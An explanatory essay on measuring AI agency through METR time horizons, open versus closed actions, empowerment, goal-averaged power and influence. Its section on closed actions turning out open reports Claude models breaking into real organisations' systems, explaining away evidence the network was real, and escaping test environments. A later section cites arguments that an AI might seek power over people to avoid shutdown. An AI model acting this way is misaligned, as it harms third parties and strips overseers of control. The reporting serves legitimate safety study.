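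These levels describe what a system can do in general, which can differ from its agency in a particular task. For example, a model with level 5 permissions can't summarise a pasted document any better than the same model with level 1 permissions.

Their rule also has trouble with spare tools. A backup search service finds nothing that the main one can't, so it adds no new outcomes. But if each service works nine days in ten, and they fail independently, the backup raises the chance of having a working search from 90 to 99 per cent, which surely increases what the agent can be relied on to do. Measuring agency in a task therefore means measuring how often a system succeeds as well as what it could achieve.

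### The time-horizon method

METR's best-known measure does this, using human working time as its unit. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, as timed on skilled people, that the system is likely to complete half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and an automatic way to score the result.
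2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one attempt of an hour and another of four hours give two hours.
3. It connects an AI model to tools and a harness and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 per cent.

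Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add that there are typically about four human attempts per task. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's value instead. They give the original curve as

> log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length, in minutes for this example. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

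Two points are enough to fix the curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. At 50 per cent the odds are even and their logarithm is 0. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 1.386. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes 2.454 doublings, so

> β = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565
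>
> α = 0.565 × log₂(137) ≈ 4.01

For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes, the curve gives

> log odds = 4.01 − 0.565 × log₂(480) ≈ −1.02, so p ≈ 0.26

Other lengths work the same way:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

If we extend the curve toward shorter tasks, success reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

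The name "time horizon" misleads people. GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is how long people take on tasks that it completes about 50% of the time, not how long it can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks, and GPT-5's chance of success on each one varies. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

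The horizon also combines depth with duration. A task may take a person all day because it has many steps or because one step is very hard. A rough calculation suggests that both matter. If GPT-5 were equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task, a 50 per cent chance of success at 137 minutes would imply an 80 per cent chance at 44 minutes. METR's figure for 80 per cent is 25 minutes, so some fairly short tasks are apparently hard for GPT-5 for reasons that have little to do with length.

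### How long the horizons are now

Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 4 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

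For its most recent results, METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, post of 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| System | When METR published the result | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
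|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | |

In January, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by ten every year.

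The intervals are wide mainly because there are few long tasks. The January enlargement raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to METR, but only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or longer. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks. The November collection helps with this shortage, but the human times for its longest tasks are estimates because paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive.

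Two further analyses of METR's data came out this autumn. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could become anything from about 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, as expected, because an error that stretches every task's length by the same factor raises the whole trend without making it steeper. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might change the trend.

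Nguyen and Fithian examined whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how difficult AI systems find it. Overall it is, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's figure of 25 minutes falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot, so it is less reliable than the figure of 2 hours 17 minutes.

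In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader complaint that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. If Lewis is right, the horizon can show that GPT-6 Astra does longer software tasks than GPT-5, but a horizon seventeen times as long doesn't mean that the model is seventeen times as capable.

### Work that a program can't score

The earlier figures come from tasks that are all scored automatically, but most jobs have no automatic score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running a scoring program. For example, a code fix may pass every test and still be too confusing for a colleague to maintain.

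The November update tested judgment directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

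*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80 per cent success, Naam's projected horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam projects a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure works out at about 12 minutes.

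The gap is large, but it doesn't directly contradict METR's results. Naam's projections convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units, and some of the gap may come from the conversion. The tasks also differ. METR writes instructions for someone who has never seen the project, whereas a request inside a company may rely on months of conversations that the model has no record of. A model can therefore be very good at self-contained software tasks and much less dependable in an office. In April, METR reported that agents could already complete some weeks-long coding tasks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. Those tasks were well defined, so the result is compatible with the 12-minute figure.

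### Screens and kitchens

METR's time-horizon tasks all take place on a computer, but machines also have agency in some physical activities. A passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination, and the car chooses the route and the manoeuvres. A coding agent can usually stop and think, but the car, as Chai and Railton point out, must sometimes avoid an accident in a split second, with no time to consult a person.

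Driverless cars and robot vacuum cleaners have agency in the physical world, but each can do only a very narrow range of household tasks. The car can't clean a floor and the vacuum cleaner can't fold a towel, whereas their owner can do both and also drive.

Physical tasks such as cooking are difficult for AI systems partly because they are hard to practice. A developer can copy a faulty program a million times, let a model try to fix each copy, and score every attempt with a test. After each attempt at cooking dinner, someone has to wash the pans and replace the ingredients. Simulated kitchens help only to the extent that simulated food behaves like real food.

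Human time would also be a poor measure of difficulty here. A person takes about half a second to catch a glass as it falls off a table, and about a week to write a substantial program. By METR's method, the catch would be among the easiest tasks recorded, yet a machine that can write the program may be unable to catch the glass. People catch things quickly because of evolution and years of childhood practice, which the half second does not include.

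Even among computer tasks, how well a system does in one activity is a weak guide to how well it does in another. METR found that time horizons in several fields besides software followed similar exponential trends but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a system had a 40-hour horizon in software and a horizon a hundred times shorter in another field, the shorter horizon would be 24 minutes.

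How two systems compare seems to carry over from one activity to another more reliably than how well either one performs. Newer models have generally improved in all the fields that show similar trends, and the eight models in the block-building experiments ranked similarly across the four tasks. A law firm choosing between two AI agents could therefore treat their coding results as some evidence about which would be better with contracts, but it would have to try them on contracts to find out whether either was good enough.

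## What difference does it make whether the possible actions are closed or open?

A law firm that tests an AI agent on contracts learns how well the agent works with the actions it had during the trial. If the agent could only pick clauses from an approved list, the firm learns little from the trial about how it would behave with a web browser and an email account. The agent would know no more about contracts than before, but it could succeed or cause trouble in ways that nobody had tested.

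With the approved list, the agent's actions were closed, because someone could write them all out in advance. With a browser and an email account, they would be open. Sheer number doesn't make the difference. A terminal, the window in which programmers type commands, accepts any text, and a keyboard with 95 printable characters can produce about 10^1978 different texts of 1,000 characters. Someone could in principle list them, but the list wouldn't show what any of them does. The rules of chess settle the effect of every move, even in positions nobody has ever reached. No rulebook does this for programs, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. (A real computer has finite memory, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it, but checking every state it could be in would take far longer than the age of the universe.)

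So the relevant list includes both actions and their effects. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts older planning programs with agents built on language models. Engineers gave a planning program a complete description of the available actions and their effects, and the program's difficulty was searching through them. A language-model agent also has to work out, while acting, what a tool will do and whether it can undo the result.

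### Other meanings of "open" and "closed"

"Closed action" and "open action" are not standard terms, and researchers use similar words for other things. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "open environments" for public networks where agents from different organisations meet and no central authority governs them. An agent in such an environment would still have closed actions if it could only accept or decline offers. MacDermott and colleagues borrow Dennett's phrase "degrees of freedom" for the range of choices a system has. They say the Go program AlphaGo has far fewer than a person, but the phrase doesn't distinguish a very long list of possible actions from a range of actions that nobody could list in full.

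Control engineers call a machine open-loop if it carries out its instructions without checking the results, and closed-loop if it uses feedback. This distinction doesn't depend on how many options the machine has. A thermostat is closed-loop and has a closed set of actions. Suppose an engineer writes a long repair script and leaves it to run unattended. The engineer chose the script from an open set, but it runs open-loop if it never checks its results.

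Eric Drexler uses "open agency" to mean a way of organising AI systems in which some models propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan, with people supervising. A travel service organised this way would still have closed actions if it could only reserve seats on listed flights.

### From the thermostat to the person

| System | What it chooses from | Closed or open |
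|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | On or off | Closed, with two options |
| Chess program | Legal moves | Closed, with twenty options at the start |
| Form-filling assistant | Menu choices, plus text in a comments box | Mostly closed |
| Coding agent with a terminal | Commands, and any program it can write | Open, within its permissions and equipment |
| Person | Words, movements, tools, requests to other people | Open, within the limits of body, money and law |

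The form-filling assistant is the borderline case. If a form has three menus with five choices each, testers could check all 125 ways to complete it. The comments box changes little if nobody reads it, but if a clerk reads it and can act on it, the assistant can ask for anything the clerk can do.

Foster points out that when developers fix a system's responses in advance, they can inspect those responses before anyone uses the system. Testers can't check a coding agent this way because it makes up its course of action while it is running. Before then, they can only test whatever produces that course of action.

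Whether the possible actions are closed or open also depends on the level of description. At the level of keystrokes, an engineer has about a hundred options, and so does an agent that types. Their actions are open only when the description includes the effects of the typing.

### How a set of actions opens

Combining actions doesn't always make the set of possible actions open. A chess program can combine moves into more games than anyone could write down, but the rules still fix the result of each. Combinations matter when nobody has worked out their joint effects. For example, permission to read files and permission to contact websites may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both can send a customer's records to a stranger.

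An agent that can write programs can create actions it didn't have before. A coding agent without a tool for comparing two spreadsheets can write one in a minute. It may also obtain existing tools by installing a free software library or finding a password in a file. People can also expand the actions a model can take by changing its scaffolding, as Reid and colleagues note. An agent that can ask others for help gains some of their options, as an engineer does when she asks a colleague to restart a server she can't reach.

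Even open action has limits, and Foster lists an agent's action vocabulary, interfaces, permissions and computing power among them. For example, a computer with no network connection can run any number of unforeseen programs, but none of them will send an email. We can therefore often name some things an agent can't do, even when nobody could list everything it can do.

### Permitted, possible and known actions

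An action is permitted if whoever has the authority to allow it does so, possible if the system could carry it out, and known if the system has the information it needs to choose it. An action can meet some of these conditions and not others. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to leave a customer database alone, but the database's password is in a settings file that the agent hasn't read. Deleting a record is possible, but neither permitted nor known. Once the agent reads the file, deletion is also known, but still not permitted.

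Removing the password changes what a system can do, whereas a rule changes only what it is permitted to do. Foster likewise separates capability from authority, and adds that authority depends on the goal. An assistant allowed to spend money on train tickets has no authority to spend it on shares, even though the same payment tool would work for both. A checkpoint that holds each payment until a person approves it makes the rule a practical barrier, provided the assistant has no other way to pay.

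People also have possible actions they don't know about. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular brain cell fire. If the patient never perceives the result, she will never know that she has this control. People also sometimes believe they have control that they lack, as when someone presses the button at a pedestrian crossing to change lights that run on a timer.

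Which actions to count depends on the question. A customer worried about her records should count every possible action, since even a forbidden one can do damage. A manager who wants to know how much work an agent will complete should count only actions that are permitted, possible and known.

### Counting options in bits

Players of the board game Othello improved their strategy when they began to consider "mobility", the number of moves available to each side. Klyubin and colleagues, writing in 2005, wanted a similar measure for any agent. Counting moves isn't enough, because two moves may have the same result and one move may have different results on different occasions. They therefore treat an agent's actions as a message that travels through the world and arrives at its own sensors. Empowerment is the most information that this message can carry:

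> empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions of some chosen length, S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and p(a) is how often the agent uses each sequence. The quantity I(A; S), called mutual information, is the average number of bits that someone who saw only S would learn about A:

> I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

Suppose a robot has four commands, each with a different result. Anyone who sees the result knows which command produced it, so if the robot uses all four equally often, the result carries log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information about the command. Now suppose two of the commands do the same thing. If the robot uses all four equally often, one result occurs half the time and the information falls to 1.5 bits. If it instead produces each of the three results a third of the time, the information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.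 This is the maximum, so it is the robot's empowerment, and the duplicate command adds nothing to it.

Other simple robots work out as follows:

| Robot's commands | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Two, always reliable | 1 bit |
| Two, but the wrong result occurs one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Two, but the wrong result occurs half the time | 0 bits |
| Four, all with random results | 0 bits |

Combining actions can add less than the number of combinations suggests, because different combinations can have the same result. A robot that can move one square up, down, left or right has 16 sequences of two moves, but they end on only nine different squares. Its empowerment over two moves is therefore log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, instead of the 4 bits it would have if each sequence ended on a different square.

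The result also depends on what the sensors register. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The choice of hand makes no difference to someone who looks only at the page, but it does to someone who also feels her hands move.

Empowerment measures what a situation allows an agent to do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. A grandmaster and a beginner in the same chess position therefore have the same empowerment, however well each of them plays.

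Wilson and colleagues distinguish this potential empowerment from actual empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere. When she is in front of an open goal, her wish to score leaves her only one option, so her actual empowerment is smaller. But if agency is the capacity to act toward goals, she has a lot of agency at that moment. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish objective empowerment from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's own beliefs about what its actions do. Someone who trusts the disconnected crossing button has more subjective than objective empowerment.

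### Influence that serves no goal

Empowerment does not depend on what anybody wants. Klyubin and colleagues say that if an animal in permanent darkness can make a flash that its own eyes detect, the flash counts toward the animal's empowerment, whether or not it is useful.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that empowerment can be high when every goal is out of reach. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three turns, and a robot decides which controls work. In one arrangement, the person can flip any one of seven switches on each turn, or none, but can't move toward any goal. Eight choices on each of three turns make 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other, the switches don't work, but the person can go straight to any goal. The person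 can reach one of the four goals on the first, second or third turn, or never reach any, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first arrangement, where they can get nothing they want, over the second, where they can get whatever they want. The switches are contrived, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that real environments also contain a lot of detail that nobody cares about. For instance, people want a room to be clean but don't mind where each speck of dust is.

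The two kinds of score are usually somewhat correlated. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments and ranked 50 situations in each, once by empowerment and once by a score based on how likely a person was to reach each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This probably overstates how closely the scores agree in general, because every possible outcome in these environments was somebody's goal, so there were no useless switches.

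### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, include goals in the measure. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and calculate it by drawing goals at random and averaging how well the agent could do at each:

> POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_R [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R is a randomly drawn goal, which gives every state a reward. V*_R is the most reward the agent could collect, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer control, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

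A companion post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, explains the idea with a choice between eating candy, eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Each is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, every amount in that range is equally likely, and the agent keeps whichever it picks. The chance that all n options are worth less than x is xⁿ, so the best of them is worth, on average,

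> ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n / (n + 1)

This gives 0.75 for three options. Someone with only one option gets 0.5, because even people with no choice sometimes get what they want. The two measures grow very differently as options increase:

| Outcomes the agent can reliably reach | Empowerment | Goal-averaged power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| 9 | 3.17 bits | 0.9 |
| 99 | 6.63 bits | 0.99 |
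| 999,999 | 19.9 bits | 0.999999 |

Power also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent must first choose between candy and waiting, and can have chocolate or a hug only if it waits. An agent that cares only about the next step has two options and a power of 0.67, while a very patient one can choose among three final outcomes and has a power of 0.75.

Turner and colleagues' basic measure assumes that the agent always finds the best action. This has the odd result that everyone has the power to win a lottery, because anyone can pick the winning numbers. They therefore define a second version that uses the best course of action the agent knows. In their example, an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but the agent can reach two of these only by choosing one exact action from an astronomical number.

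If rewards are uniform as before, an agent that knows all five outcomes has a power of 0.83 at the fork. An agent that hasn't found the two hidden outcomes has 0.75, and one that knows nothing and acts at random has 0.5. Knowledge also changes which branch gives more power. The fully informed agent has more power on the right (0.75 versus 0.67), while the agent that hasn't found the hidden outcomes has more on the left (0.67 versus 0.5).

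Somebody still has to choose the goals for the measure. If some of them concern the position of the switches, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' useless switchboard does give its user power. Turner and colleagues accept that even a dead end gets the highest score if the only goal is to be there. Choosing the goals and their weights is much like choosing the list of activities for a comparison of breadth.

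In a note added in 2023, the companion post's writer called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend), objecting that it gives an unrealistic picture of how rewards work in training. This objection counts against using the theory to predict that AI systems will seek power, but it matters less for the definition, which can still describe how much a situation allows an agent to achieve.

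### Estimates for language-model agents

Both measures work well on small grids, where a researcher can list every action and result. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried to measure empowerment in agents that read and write text. They used "effective empowerment", which is how much an agent's actual choices reveal about what happens later. Unlike the original measure, it depends on the agent's skill and habits as well as its situation.

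Their method starts with records of an agent at work. A neural network learns to pick the observation that actually came later from a batch, first using only what the agent saw at the time, then using the agent's action too. The more the action helps, the higher the estimate. Because the network learns which descriptions mean the same thing, "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" don't count as different results.

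In text versions of two simple puzzles, Song and colleagues could also calculate the true values, and their estimates had correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them. Effective empowerment was much lower for agents that did not reason in writing before acting. In a grid with movable boxes, it was 0.01 bits for these agents, compared with 0.19 bits for agents that did.

Results were more mixed on realistic tasks. Song and colleagues tested four models on working copies of websites. On three of the four types of site, models with higher effective empowerment also did better at their tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39.

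Some high scores were misleading. In a simulated shop's customer service department, the smaller models invented invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. Because their actions affected what they saw next, they scored higher than a larger model, although all the models failed nearly every task. On the copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5 left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit, in 40 per cent of its runs. This raised its score even though it was failing at its task.

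The most useful result concerns the moment when an agent gains new options. Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website and left the agents to find them. GPT-4o, when it could remember its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so these estimates are rough.) A monitor based on this method might detect that an agent had gained access to something important, even if no one had listed it as a danger.

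Like the block-building tests, the study used models that are now out of date and had no human participants. Song and colleagues add that more options don't always help, since one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

### Why open action is hard to measure

The formula for empowerment requires the probability of every result of every action, and Turner and colleagues assume a finite set of actions and states. When the possible actions are open, there is no complete list of them. Song and colleagues avoid needing one by sampling what agents do, but a sample can't include an action the agent has never tried. For example, if a coding agent could delete a database but never did so during the test, the estimate would leave that action out.

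Someone also has to decide which results count as different. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes fixing a resolution, or a level of noise in the sensors, to keep empowerment finite. A robot that can stop anywhere along a one-metre rail has 6.6 bits of empowerment if positions count as different when they are a centimetre apart, and about 10 bits if they count as different at a millimetre.

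When an agent can write text, its empowerment in bits no longer reflects what people care about. An agent that can save any text of 1,000 characters has 6,570 bits of empowerment over the contents of that file, though nearly all of those possible texts are gibberish. By the same measure, the choice of whether to release a new version of a payment service provides at most 1 bit.

Goal-averaged power has the opposite problem. In the simple case, an agent that can reach a million outcomes scores 0.999999 and one that can reach a billion scores 0.999999999, so a coding agent and a software engineer would both score almost 1. More realistic goals would give them different scores, since most outcomes are worthless and a few are valuable and hard to reach. But then the result would depend mainly on which goals were chosen and on estimates of how well each agent could achieve them.

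When a system's possible actions are open, testing particular goals and stating what the system can't do is usually more informative than trying to list every action. A tester can't list every program that a coding agent might write, but can disconnect the computer from the internet, which limits the agent only if the connection is really off.

### When closed actions turn out to be open

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four security exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In all four cases, a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

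The possible actions included far more than the testers thought. The models had false information about what was possible, but they found out otherwise. The instructions also did not specify which systems the exercise covered, so it was unclear which actions were permitted. This does not excuse breaking into other organisations' computers, since those organisations had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic's first report, in July, treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. After investigating further, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that the internet was real and by pursuing the task recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. It treated a possible action as a permitted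 one. When researchers reran parts of this case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Another model stopped as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real. This may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

A model's actions can exceed the intended limits even without a mistake in the set-up. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions there.

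Anthropic believes that checking the connection would have prevented the four incidents. That check would not have helped the British testers, who knew that the connection was on. They needed the model to do only what it was permitted to do.

Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that can be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the four incidents, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true, so the figures may not show what these models would do on a real network.

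## How does influence over other actors count toward agency?

Many open actions work through other people, as when an engineer phones a colleague to restart a server she can't reach. Such influence counts toward agency to the extent that it helps the system reach its goal. But the other people have goals too, and influence can change what they can do even when the system gains nothing from it.

### Power to and power over

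In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes two meanings of "power". "Power to" is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. "Power over" someone is the ability to get that person to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. An engineer who learns a new programming language gains power to write more programs, while a manager who can make her work on Sunday has power over her.

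Agency, as the capacity to act toward goals, is a form of "power to". Power over others can be a means to it. Bales gives two reasons an AI system might seek power over people: they could do useful work for the system, and they might otherwise switch it off.

Power over someone doesn't necessarily harm them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains but has the players' consent and acts for their benefit. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power. A chess program that gives check forces its opponent to respond, but this isn't domination because the opponent agreed to play by those rules.

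The psychologist Albert Bandura described how people get things done through others. Bandura (2018), in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, distinguishes three forms of agency:

- **Individual:** people act directly on what they can control.
- **Proxy:** they influence others who have the resources, knowledge or means to act for them.
- **Collective:** they pool their knowledge and resources and act together.

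The engineer on the phone is using proxy agency. How much this adds to what she can do depends on the proxy. If her colleague answers four calls in five and can restart the server nine times in ten, she can get it restarted 72 per cent of the time, whereas she could never restart it herself.

AI systems can use proxies too. A forum post, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, points out that a system that is bad at physically solving Rubik's Cubes can pay or persuade people to solve them. A list of what a system can do by itself may therefore leave out much of what it can bring about.

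The term "proxy agency" can cause confusion. *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2023) uses it for acting on someone else's behalf, while Bandura uses it for getting someone else to act on one's own behalf. When an engineer gets a colleague to restart the server, the colleague has proxy agency in the first sense and the engineer has it in the second.

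### Five channels of influence

| Channel | How it changes what someone does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changes what they believe or want | Their attention |
| Command | Gives them an order they have reason to obey | Recognised authority |
| Payment | Makes the action worth their while | Money and a willing seller |
| Control of information | Changes which options they know about | Being their source for the facts |
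| Being depended on | Makes it costly for them to refuse or leave | A lack of good alternatives |

A system may have only some of these channels. A coding agent can usually try to persuade its user, and it controls some information by choosing which test results to mention in its summary. It can pay people only if someone gives it a budget, and command them only if an employer tells staff to follow its instructions.

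Control of information is especially hard to detect from the outside. *TourMart* (2026) considers AI travel agents that might steer customers toward hotels paying a higher commission. Platforms usually test a change by showing it to some customers and comparing their bookings with those of other customers. A message that steers a traveller to an unsuitable hotel can raise bookings just as much as one that finds a better match, so the platform can't learn from this test whether its customers benefited.

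### Why resources are not influence

Money, votes and computers can all give an agent influence, but the amount of a resource an agent has doesn't show how much influence it gives. In voting, influence is easy to calculate. The Banzhaf index counts how often each voter's support is necessary for a proposal to pass. Suppose three shareholders, A, B and C, have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. B and C score equally on the index, despite their different numbers of votes, because A needs the support of either one to pass a proposal.

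| Who votes yes | Total votes | Does it pass? | Whose vote is necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | Yes | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | Yes | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | Yes | A |
| B and C | 50 | No | |

Nobody can pass a proposal alone. A's vote is necessary three times, and B's and C's once each, which makes five in all. Their shares of the power are therefore

> A = 3/5, B = 1/5, C = 1/5

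B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because each can pass a proposal only with A's help.

Persuasion can change these shares without changing how many votes each actor holds. If A persuades C to always vote with A, the two have 51 votes and B's 49 give it no power. If B persuades C instead, B controls 50 votes and A has 50, so neither can pass anything without the other and each has half the power.

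The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true of real shareholders. It also doesn't account for what shareholders want. Like empowerment, it measures the ability to affect outcomes, whether or not the effect serves a goal.

### Measuring a platform's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a company can change its users' behaviour by changing its software. Their definition is, in slightly simplified notation,

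> P = max over f of (1/N) Σ_u E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

N is the number of users and f is a change the company could make. z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what they would do after the change. dist measures how different the two are, and E averages over chance.

Suppose a video site could make one of two changes. One would lead every user to watch an extra hour of news a week. The other would lead half the users to watch three hours more and half three hours less. The second change would leave the average viewing time the same, but each user's viewing would change by three hours. If these were the site's only options, its performative power over news viewing would be three hours a week.

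Because the definition takes the largest effect, measuring the effect of any one change gives a minimum. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advert from second place to first brought 0.0048 more clicks per showing, an increase of 21 per cent. A search engine can do much more than swap two adverts, so its full power over clicks is presumably greater.

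The definition can be applied without a model of the market or knowledge of the company's aims. Because it doesn't take those aims into account, it isn't a measure of agency. Under this definition, a company that accidentally broke its site's search page would show great power over its users, even though the change served none of the company's goals.

Hardt and colleagues also show that performative power depends on users' alternatives. In their model, users adapt to a service only if the trouble of adapting is no greater than the service's advantage over their best alternative. If a coding service is worth £100 a month to a customer and her best alternative is worth £90, she will put up with at most £10 worth of trouble a month to keep it. Two competing firms with equally good services can each end up with no performative power. The model assumes that users always go to whichever firm is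 better for them, but real customers have saved files and habits that make switching harder, so they may stay dependent even when there is a good rival.

Performative power concerns a particular company and its users. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) proposes a broader concept, "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments containing other agents. It argues that the usual idea of artificial general intelligence neglects how other agents affect what a system can do. A chess program can dominate its opponent's choices in every game, but it has no influence in a salary negotiation or an auction, where a system with high power-intelligence for bargaining would do well.

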